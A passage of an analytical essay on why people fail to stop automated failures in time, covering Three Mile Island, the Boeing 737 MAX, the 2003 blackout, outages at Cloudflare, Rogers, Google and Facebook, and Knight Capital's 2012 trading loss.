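| Stage, and who could act | More time | Better information | Clearer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's sale, 2:32–2:41 (its traders) | No | Probably | No |
| Price collapse, 2:41–2:45:28 (exchange staff) | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely |
| Iberia, 10:30–12:03 (control room) | No | Possibly | Possibly |
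| Oscillations and lull, 12:03–12:32 (control room) | No | Probably | No |
| Voltage rise, 12:32:00–12:32:57 (control room) | Probably | No | No |
| Cascade, 12:32:57–12:33:19 (control room) | Only with many more minutes | No | No |

The fund's traders had enough time to act and could cancel their own order. They would probably have slowed the sale if they had known how few real buyers were left, although the sale followed a rule that ignored price, which suggests that nobody planned to watch it closely. Exchange staff could see the price falling, but on a day of heavy losses they could not tell that something had broken without knowing that the buyers had gone.

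The Iberian morning is the hardest stage to judge. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so an early precaution might have worked. EPRI asked why nobody had started hydroelectric plants, which start quickly. If operators thought the merit order prevented them from doing so, authority was a limit. If they knew they could override it but judged the margin sufficient, the limit was understanding. The parties' accounts don't settle the question, because each side has an interest in blaming the other. The utilities' association told Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) that Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated warnings about voltage. Red Eléctrica (2026) responded to the panel's report that it had not failed and that generators had fallen short of their duties. The panel did not assign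 liability.

During the oscillations, the operators had the time and authority to act, and did. They could have reconnected reactors in the ten quiet minutes before 12:32. Leaving them off was defensible given the readings, which showed that the voltage was normal and had recently dipped. A live figure for the remaining margin would have given the operators a reason to reconnect.

From 12:32:00, time limited what operators could do. They had been connecting reactors all morning and would probably have connected more if the voltage had risen over ten minutes instead of one. After the first large trip, no realistic amount of extra time would have helped someone switching reactors by hand. EPRI notes that few Spanish reactors could switch on automatically. If more had been able to, the 57 seconds before that trip might have been enough.

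## Failures that people had time to stop but misread

The case that comprehension limits intervention rests on failures in which people had time to act but misunderstood what was happening, unlike the last minute of the Iberian blackout, when better information would not have helped the control room. The misunderstanding usually began as a plausible explanation of the first signs. It lasted because a display showed the command sent to the equipment instead of its actual state, or because automation kept hiding the fault. In the worst cases, people then took corrective action based on the misunderstanding and did more damage than the original fault.

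### A light that showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Reactor fuel still gives off heat just after a shutdown, so it must stay covered with water. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

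The control panel had a light for this valve, but the light indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

Two minutes into the accident, as pressure fell, two emergency pumps started automatically and pushed about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. This was more than enough to replace the water being lost, which averaged 320 gallons a minute over the first 100 minutes, including water the operators drained themselves. But the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank whose water level normally shows how full the system is, and that level was rising. Their training had taught them never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick switched one off and cut the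 other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The water level in the pressurizer was rising because the system was losing water. As pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the pumps, even with the valve stuck open. Operators elsewhere have also made failures worse while trying to fix them. Knight Capital's staff increased their losses in 2012 by rolling back software that was working, and Enbridge's controllers restarted a ruptured oil pipeline in 2010.

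Over the next two hours the operators explained away one contrary sign after another. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and the shift supervisor thought it was still cooling after the valve had opened briefly. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. Frederick did not know where the water had come from, so he recommended switching off the sump pumps in case it was radioactive. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, the crew turned them off to protect them, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

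The control room made these signs harder to sort. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. Eight minutes into the accident, someone discovered that two valves had been blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag had covered one of the lights that showed this. The blockage had little effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to think about.

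The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 and stopped the leak. It is uncertain who thought of closing it. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

By about 6:00 there was evidence of damaged fuel. The crew closed the valve some twenty minutes later but did not turn the emergency pumps back on for almost another hour, which suggests that they still did not know the reactor was short of water. Extra time would have helped only if it brought in someone with a fresh view. More authority would not have helped, since the crew had already used theirs to override automatic protection that was working. A light showing the valve's actual position would probably have been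 enough.

### An assumption of immediate action

The operators at Three Mile Island had two hours to intervene. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had minutes, and the aircraft's designers had assumed that pilots would need almost no time to respond.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. One faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop it for good, pilots had to flip two cutout switches, after which they had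 to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the fault, need no exceptional skill to counter it, follow memorised procedures and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls.

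These assumptions led Boeing to classify the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. In terms of the NRC's formula for reactor crews, Boeing had treated the chances of running out of time and of making a wrong diagnosis as both close to zero.

Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the air, the failed sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggered alerts about both. The stabilizer was therefore only one of several problems facing a crew, each with its own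 checklist.

The Lion Air crew countered MCAS by hand more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few movements. They did not use the cutout switches. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabilizer, a fault with a standard procedure. MCAS instead moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after each correction, so every correction appeared to work. This probably made the fault harder to recognise as a runaway, though the flight recorder cannot show what the crew believed.

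On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor error, stick shaker and instrument disagreements. After several automatic movements, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, turned it off again and flew to the destination with manual trim. His test took a few moments and showed him which system was at fault.

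Boeing could cite this flight to support its statement that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure (Koenig and Krisher, *Safety board*, Associated Press), but the captain who succeeded did not act immediately either. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

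Lack of understanding was probably what most limited the Lion Air crew, who had roughly eight minutes and needed nobody's permission to act. The Ethiopian case is less clear. After the first accident, the FAA had told pilots to put the switches in cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control columns to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS then acted once more. The crew had identified the right switches, but more height or a less tilted stabilizer might have given them time to recover. These judgements are tentative. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt,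 emphasised that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will act immediately and correctly test that assumption against every alert a failure could set off. It also asked the FAA to require diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most.

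### A fault that kept repairing itself

Engineers who misread a software failure often mistake it for an attack. Cloudflare, a company that sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block malicious requests, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. According to the account it published that day (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers changed database permissions at 11:05 UTC, and a query that built a configuration file then began to return duplicate rows. The file, which helped Cloudflare's software tell human visitors from bots, doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes customers' traffic. That software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages.

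People noticed the problem quickly but took much longer to diagnose it. An automated test detected it at 11:31, an engineer was investigating a minute later, and the company set up an incident call at 11:35. The engineers were not confident that the configuration file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors.

The fault was hard to identify because it was intermittent. The automation built a new copy of the file every five minutes by querying a database that engineers were updating gradually. The network recovered when the query ran on a part that still worked as before and produced a good file, then failed again when it received a bad one. This looked more like an attacker starting and stopping at will than a fault in the company's own software, which rarely comes and goes like this. The failure became steady only when every part of the database was producing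 bad files.

Two other things supported the theory of an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely outside its network, coincidentally went down at about the same time, and some engineers inferred that somebody was targeting both. A network of hijacked devices known as Aisuru had also recently carried out a series of very large attacks, and staff wondered in the incident chat whether this was the next one.

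Cloudflare's timeline also records a second mistake. The first visible symptom was a slow storage service called Workers KV, and the team tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. But the service was failing because it depended on the crashed software. Cloudflare does not say when the team dropped the attack theory, so it is impossible to tell how much of the two hours each mistake took up.

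At 13:05, the engineers made Workers KV and a login service bypass the crashed version of the software. This generic mitigation reduced the impact half an hour before anyone was sure that the file was the cause. The team stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place across the network by 14:30, but the last services did not recover until 17:06.

Every minute of an outage adds to its harm, so it is better to ask how much of that harm people could have avoided than whether they stopped it in time. Once the engineers were confident about the file, the repair took 53 minutes. If they had known at 11:35 and worked at the same speed, the main outage would have lasted about an hour instead of three. Nobody needed extra authority to make the repair, and the company does not mention any wait for permission.

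ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) notes that, from outside, the failures appeared as server errors, which pointed to a problem in processing requests rather than in the network's connections. But an attack that overloads servers can produce the same errors, so they would not have ruled out an attack at 11:35. A record of recent changes might have been more useful. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that software changes caused more than half of 348 published incidents. The share is approximate because a language model did most of the labelling, with accuracy of just over 80 per cent on a hand-checked subset. Even so, a change made in the past half hour is a good first guess at the cause.

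### How often people have to step in

For software, a broader source of evidence is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which gathers public reports of failures. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Courtney Nash, who runs the database, searched its more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, and a closer reading showed that automation had played a part in 189 of them. Nash then coded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether people had to intervene.

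People had to intervene in 75 per cent of the 189 incidents, which contradicts the idea that automation removes the need for people who understand the system. Nash also found that automation could play several roles in the same incident and could unexpectedly make matters worse.

Chance alone would put the true figure for similar reports between about 69 and 81 per cent, rather than exactly 75, but the way the reports reached the database matters more. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, describes the contents as whatever companies chose to publish, from social media posts to detailed reviews. When automation fixes a fault in seconds, customers may never notice, and the company has little reason to report it. InfoQ, a software news site, reported that an earlier study of the database found few near misses, meaning incidents that needed a response but had no noticeable effect on customers.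 Leaving out faults that automation fixed by itself inflates the 75 per cent. Short status updates may lower it, because they can omit that an engineer stepped in. The keyword search also misses reports whose writers described automation in other words.

The study does not measure misdiagnosis either. It counts an intervention whether an engineer restarts a server after reading a clear alert or a team spends two hours on the wrong theory. The length of the incidents cannot separate the two cases. Nash found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents, and she warned that companies decide for themselves when an incident starts and ends. The VOID findings show that people are still needed when automation fails, at least in the failures that companies write about, but they are weak evidence about how often those people understand the problem.

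### Whether misdiagnosis is only hindsight

Critics of the argument from understanding can object that investigators always find a misread signal. Once investigators know that the valve was open, a hot pipe looks like an obvious clue, and they can tell a similar story about almost any accident. If every failure turns out to be a misdiagnosis, calling a failure a misdiagnosis explains nothing. Cook's warning about hindsight applies here and is a good reason to distrust lists of missed clues, including the one from Three Mile Island above.

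Some of the better evidence predates the accident at Three Mile Island, so it does not depend on knowing the outcome. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The President's Commission found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written, more than a year before the accident, that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility had raised similar concerns, but nobody passed clear instructions to the plants. Since crews at two plants made the same mistake, the cause was more likely the training and instruments they shared than one crew's carelessness.

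Comparing crews who had roughly the same time to handle the same fault also helps. Two Lion Air crews met the same sensor error in the same aircraft, and one landed safely. The safe landing shows that a crew could find the answer in flight, but two flights can't show why only one crew did. The relief-valve experiment at Halden is stronger evidence because more crews faced the same fault with the same time, and the result varied with what their display showed.

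People's actions at the time are also evidence that they misread a failure. The Three Mile Island crew drained water from a reactor that was already losing it, which operators would not do if they believed it was losing water. Investigators therefore do not have to infer the crew's wrong belief from the damage. The evidence from Cloudflare is weaker because it comes from the company's own account of the day. Its engineers were also considering a reasonable theory that fitted most of what they could see.

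Davis-Besse also supports the other side. The operators misread the same instrument and responded in the same way, but nothing serious followed. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off far less heat after shutdown, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. A plant with a wider safety margin can survive a wrong diagnosis for longer, but somebody still has to correct it before the margin runs out.

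## Failures that disable the tools needed to understand them

The operators at Three Mile Island and the engineers at Cloudflare had signs of the fault but misread them. In other failures, the signs stop arriving because the fault also disables the equipment people use for diagnosis. An alarm system can fail silently. A monitor can fail along with the system it monitors because both depend on the same component. Congestion on a shared network can keep engineers' commands from getting through. Staff can also lose the logins, phones or building access they need to reach the equipment.

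### An alarm system that stopped without an alarm

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, in the utility FirstEnergy's area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, computer records and grid data.

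FirstEnergy's control room used software that collected readings from the grid and sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing a single event, and new events piled up behind it until they overflowed its memory. The rest of the software kept collecting correct data, so operators could still have looked up the state of any line, but FirstEnergy had no system to warn them that the alarm program had failed.

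| Time | On the grid and the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about it at 14:32, but the operators have seen no alarm |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages go to IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A second major line hits a tree and stays out | No alarm |
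| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody asks whether alarms are arriving |
| 15:32 | A third line hits a tree and stays out | Power plants and other control centres start calling |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips under heavy load | The cascade can no longer be stopped by hand |

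The operators worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing that they had no alarms. IT staff had the clearest evidence, since they knew that both servers had failed and would have known that this stopped the alarms. When they restarted the main server, its start-up checks showed every program running, so they assumed the problem was solved.

AEP's call at 14:32 was also good evidence that the alarms had failed, because AEP had recorded a trip on a line the two companies shared and FirstEnergy's screens had shown nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the trip, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarm and saw no problem. After 15:35 one operator guessed that the trouble was "somebody else's problem".

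The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the region's grid, might have corrected them, but its own software for calculating the state of the grid was not working properly because it lacked data on a line that another Ohio utility had lost at 14:02. MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

### Silence as false evidence

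People who know they have lost their alarms can compensate. If FirstEnergy's operators had known, they could have checked each line on their screens, though this is slow and tiring, and they would have had reason to treat a call from a neighbouring utility as their best source. Instead, they took the lack of alarms as evidence that their grid was healthy, and dismissed accurate reports because of it.

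Suppose a neighbour's call puts the chance that a line has tripped at 50 per cent, and a working alarm system sounds for 99 of every 100 trips. If the system is working and the operator has heard no alarm, the chance of a trip falls to about 1 per cent. If the system is dead, it would be silent either way, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. An operator who reasons correctly but doesn't know the system is dead will therefore dismiss a warning that deserves immediate attention.

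FirstEnergy's operators had some reason to doubt the premise. Staff told the task force that the alarm software had failed before, and one operator said its failure did not surprise him. Reports from several separate organisations should also have carried more weight than a single call.

The paper charts in the control room were misleading in the same way. They kept scrolling after the servers failed, and the pens drew the last valid reading as a straight line, which was harder to notice than a blank chart would have been. The investigators found no sign that any operator reported this, although someone said "flatlining" in a phone call at 15:01.

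### Monitors that fail with the system

On 12 June 2025, an outage at Google Cloud also took down the page where Google reports such outages. A Google program called Service Control checks requests to the company's cloud services against customers' policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region.

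Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had disabled infrastructure that its status page depended on, according to the copy of its report published by Ventrata, a customer. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that users' complaints on outage trackers, and then the media, revealed the problem before Google did. BTW Media's *one policy every region* adds that the outage did not directly affect existing infrastructure, but that Google's monitoring products and management console returned errors. Customers who relied on those products could be unable to monitor servers that were still working. An earlier notice could have spared customers an hour of looking for a fault in their own software, though it would not have repaired Service Control.

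On 8 July 2022, an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, left its engineers without the tools they needed. During the roughly 26-hour outage, more than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet and other services, and many could not call the emergency number 911. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, commissioned a review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

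At 4:43 a.m. Rogers staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' traffic to the company's core network. Without the filter, those routers sent the core routers far more routing data than they could process, crashing them within minutes.

The outage was obvious, but Rogers engineers could not see what had caused it. The management network they used to reach the routers ran over the same core network that had failed, and the operations centre had no backup link from another provider. At first they could not read the failed routers' error logs. Most staff also had phones on the Rogers network, so the incident managers struggled to reach one another. The first staff got to the operations centre after two hours and seven minutes, and Rogers took almost five hours to send out SIM cards from rival networks.

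Rogers had also made more than one change to its network that night. The engineers first tried to reverse the wrong one, and they concentrated on the crashed core routers instead of the distribution routers flooding them. At 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two competitors, Bell and Telus, of possible cyberattacks. The same suspicion would mislead Cloudflare's engineers in 2025. Rogers took about 14 hours to pinpoint the cause.

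### Crowded out or cut off

Xona Partners describe the Rogers outage as a failure of a shared dependency. A flood of routing data crashed the core routers, which then could not carry anyone's traffic, including engineers' commands. The flood makes the outage resemble crowding out, in which the network still works but other traffic keeps engineers' commands from getting through. Reserving capacity for engineers helps with crowding out, but not when the core has crashed.

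FirstEnergy's computer failure was closer to crowding out, though it happened inside one control system and not on a public network. Between 14:20 and 14:25 several of the company's remote terminals in substations stopped working, and it believed that queued data had overloaded them. After both servers failed, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds may have taken up to 59 seconds. An operator opening three screens in a row could have waited nearly three minutes. FirstEnergy found this delay in later tests, so it is uncertain how much it hindered anyone on the day. Slow data can mislead people even when it is accurate, as Knight Capital's delayed risk monitor did in 2012.

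### What a shared dependency costs

People underestimate the risk of losing a system and its monitor together if they treat the two failures as independent. The chance that both are down is

P(both down) = P(system down) × P(monitor down, given that the system is down)

Suppose that a system and its monitor are each down 0.1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down one millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year. If half of the system's outages also take down the monitor, both are down 0.05 per cent of the time, or 4.4 hours a year, which is 500 times as long.

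| Share of system outages that also take the monitor down | Time both are down each year | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds | – |
| 1 in 100 | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 1 in 10 | 53 minutes | 100 times |
| 1 in 2 | 4.4 hours | 500 times |

The monitor is down 0.1 per cent of the time in every row, so a supplier's reliability figure would not distinguish the rows. Even a dependency that disables the monitor in one outage out of a hundred makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

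A company seldom has enough outages to measure what share of them disable its monitor. If the monitor kept working through all of the last ten, the true share could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Engineers learn more by listing what each tool depends on. Such a list would have shown that Rogers' management network could not work without the core network.

When Cloudflare's separately hosted status page failed during the outage, its engineers had some reason to suspect an attack, because independent failures should very rarely happen at the same time.

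### Engineers who could not get in

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, according to Communications of the ACM, and lasted about six hours. According to the company's account (Facebook, 2021), a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres, disconnected the whole backbone by mistake. A bug in the tool Facebook used to block such commands let this one through.

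An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. The servers that translate Facebook's web addresses into numerical ones stop advertising themselves to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres, since that usually means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all did this at once, although they were still working. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's services, and many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages stopped working.

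Facebook also had out-of-band access, a separate route to its equipment that should work when the main network does not. That route was down too, and the company did not explain why. It sent engineers to the data centres, but security designed to keep intruders out made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause only once they were on site.

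Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff were locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's own account does not mention badges and attributes the delay at the data centres to the time needed to activate secure access procedures. Both may be true, but only the second comes from the people who made the repair. The company's head of infrastructure thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

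### How lost information used up the time

Operators in Ohio had an hour to intervene, from the loss of the line at 15:05 to the Sammis-Star trip just before 16:06. The remedy was load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to protect the rest. The task force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, when another line failed. It doubted that these cuts would have saved that line, because a tree was already touching it, but concluded that shedding load then would have kept Sammis-Star in service. Just before Sammis-Star tripped, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts.

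FirstEnergy's operators began to recognise their situation at about 15:45, when they had some 20 minutes left to act. The company had no automatic load shedding, and the operators could disconnect only a few customers remotely, so most of the load shedding would have required staff on site. They were short of time because they had spent the first 40 minutes unaware that anything was wrong.

More time alone would probably not have changed the outcome, because at 15:56 the operators still believed that the main trouble was on AEP's system and were not moving toward a helpful action. Clearer authority would not have helped either, since the rules already gave them the right and the duty to shed load, though people with that right often hesitate to use it. MISO's authority was less clear. The task force described MISO's dispatchers as having the authority to shed load, but also wrote that MISO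 lacked clear authority to act.

Working alarms would probably have been enough to prevent the blackout, because they would have shown operators each line failure as it happened, when a smaller cut in demand was needed. This is uncertain, because when a large generator failed at 13:31, while the alarms still worked, nobody at FirstEnergy checked whether the grid could survive another loss. The operators had also never practised a major emergency on a simulator.

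*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the grid's rules, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to people's decisions and failures to act. Events in the IT department support this view. If someone there had phoned the control room when the second server failed at 14:54, the operators would have learned, 72 minutes before the cascade, that they had no alarms. Missing information limited the operators, and either that call or a repaired program would have supplied it.

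Diagnosis took up more than half of the 26-hour outage at Rogers. With the error logs and a working connection to the routers, the engineers would probably have found the deleted filter much sooner. They would still have needed hours to restore service, because they had to reconnect phones gradually to avoid a second overload. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone was waiting for permission. Rogers has since built a separate management network and added backup links. The CRTC wrote in *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

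Even if Facebook's engineers had known at 11:40 exactly which command caused the outage, they could not have fixed it remotely, because both remote routes to the routers were down. Somebody would still have had to travel to a data centre and get through its security. Facebook had rehearsed large failures by taking whole regions offline, and it credited those drills with a smooth restart. But it had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone, and such a drill might have revealed that the engineers would be locked out.

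## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in August 2012

Unlike Facebook's engineers, staff at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, could reach the equipment they had to repair. Senior staff saw trouble on their screens as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, but Knight's software traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The staff had far longer than they needed to turn a system off, although the rapid losses seem to support the argument that speed limits human intervention.

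Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order gives totals for the 45 minutes but no minute-by-minute record.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

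Knight's SMARS router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part.

The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of its router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which disconnected it from Power Peg, and did not retest the function. If anything started Power Peg after that, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

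For the new programme, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new code instead. Technicians began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, but one technician missed a server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

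When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

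Knight first put the loss at $440 million, more than the $289 million of revenue it had earned in the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. In October the firm put the final loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position, Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

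### What people could see

The first sign of the fault was a series of automatic e-mails, which an internal system began sending at 8:01 a.m. in response to orders for early trading. They named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A reader who recognized the name Power Peg would have learned that a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 was somehow involved in that morning's orders. The SEC called the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened.

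At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions build up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where these came from. PMON, the tool that displayed them, tracked positions only after the trades had happened and gave no automatic alerts. It also did not show account limits, so the person watching had to know that this account's limit was $2 million. PMON lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

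Citing the exchange and anonymous employees, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) reported in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that exchange officials and some Knight employees spotted the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. According to the trade publication Advanced Trading, the delay mystified other traders because firms usually keep their programmers on high alert just after introducing new software.

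Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not say when this happened, so the share of the loss it caused cannot be calculated.

### How much of the loss speed explains

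Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Its unwanted positions, $6.65 billion in all, grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had linked the 33 Account's $2 million limit to order entry, the limit would have stopped the router in less than a second at that rate.

| Router stopped after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
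| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures assume a constant rate, but the real rate probably varied. The fault began on one server and later spread, which suggests a slower start. The positions are net, so they leave out shares that Knight bought and then sold again within the 45 minutes. The loss also depended on how Knight later got rid of the shares. A small position is easier to sell without moving the price, so an early stop might have cost even less than the table shows. The calculation for the $2 million limit also assumes that every unwanted trade went into the 33 Account and that the account started the day empty.

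A $2 million limit might also have caused false trips at a firm of Knight's size, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. A limit a hundred times higher, $200 million, would have tripped after about 81 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

Before Knight's failure, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) described a similar hypothetical case, in which a faulty algorithm places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to detect the problem, the firm would have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

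Only an automatic limit could therefore have kept Knight's loss trivial, as the argument from speed holds, but that argument does not explain a loss of $460 million. At the average rate of loss, nine-tenths of the damage came after the first four and a half minutes. The firm in Haldane's 2003 example took 47 minutes to realise that it was insolvent, whereas Knight's staff noticed the unwanted positions almost as soon as the market opened, and the firm still needed 45 minutes to stop the trading.

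### Stopping did not require a diagnosis

Disconnecting the router from the market would have ended the trading even if nobody knew about the flag, the counter or the eighth server.

Someone had to know which system to disconnect, and the mixed contents of the 33 Account made that harder. This would excuse some delay. But the technology team must have suspected the router by the time it removed code from the router's servers, and it could have disconnected the router instead. Before that, Knight could have stopped sending orders altogether. That would have been costly, but the firm's revenue in the previous quarter averaged about $4.6 million per trading day, less than it lost in half a minute at the average rate. The comparison leaves out what Knight might have owed customers whose orders it failed to fill, though those claims would have had to be enormous to make stopping cost more than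 continuing.

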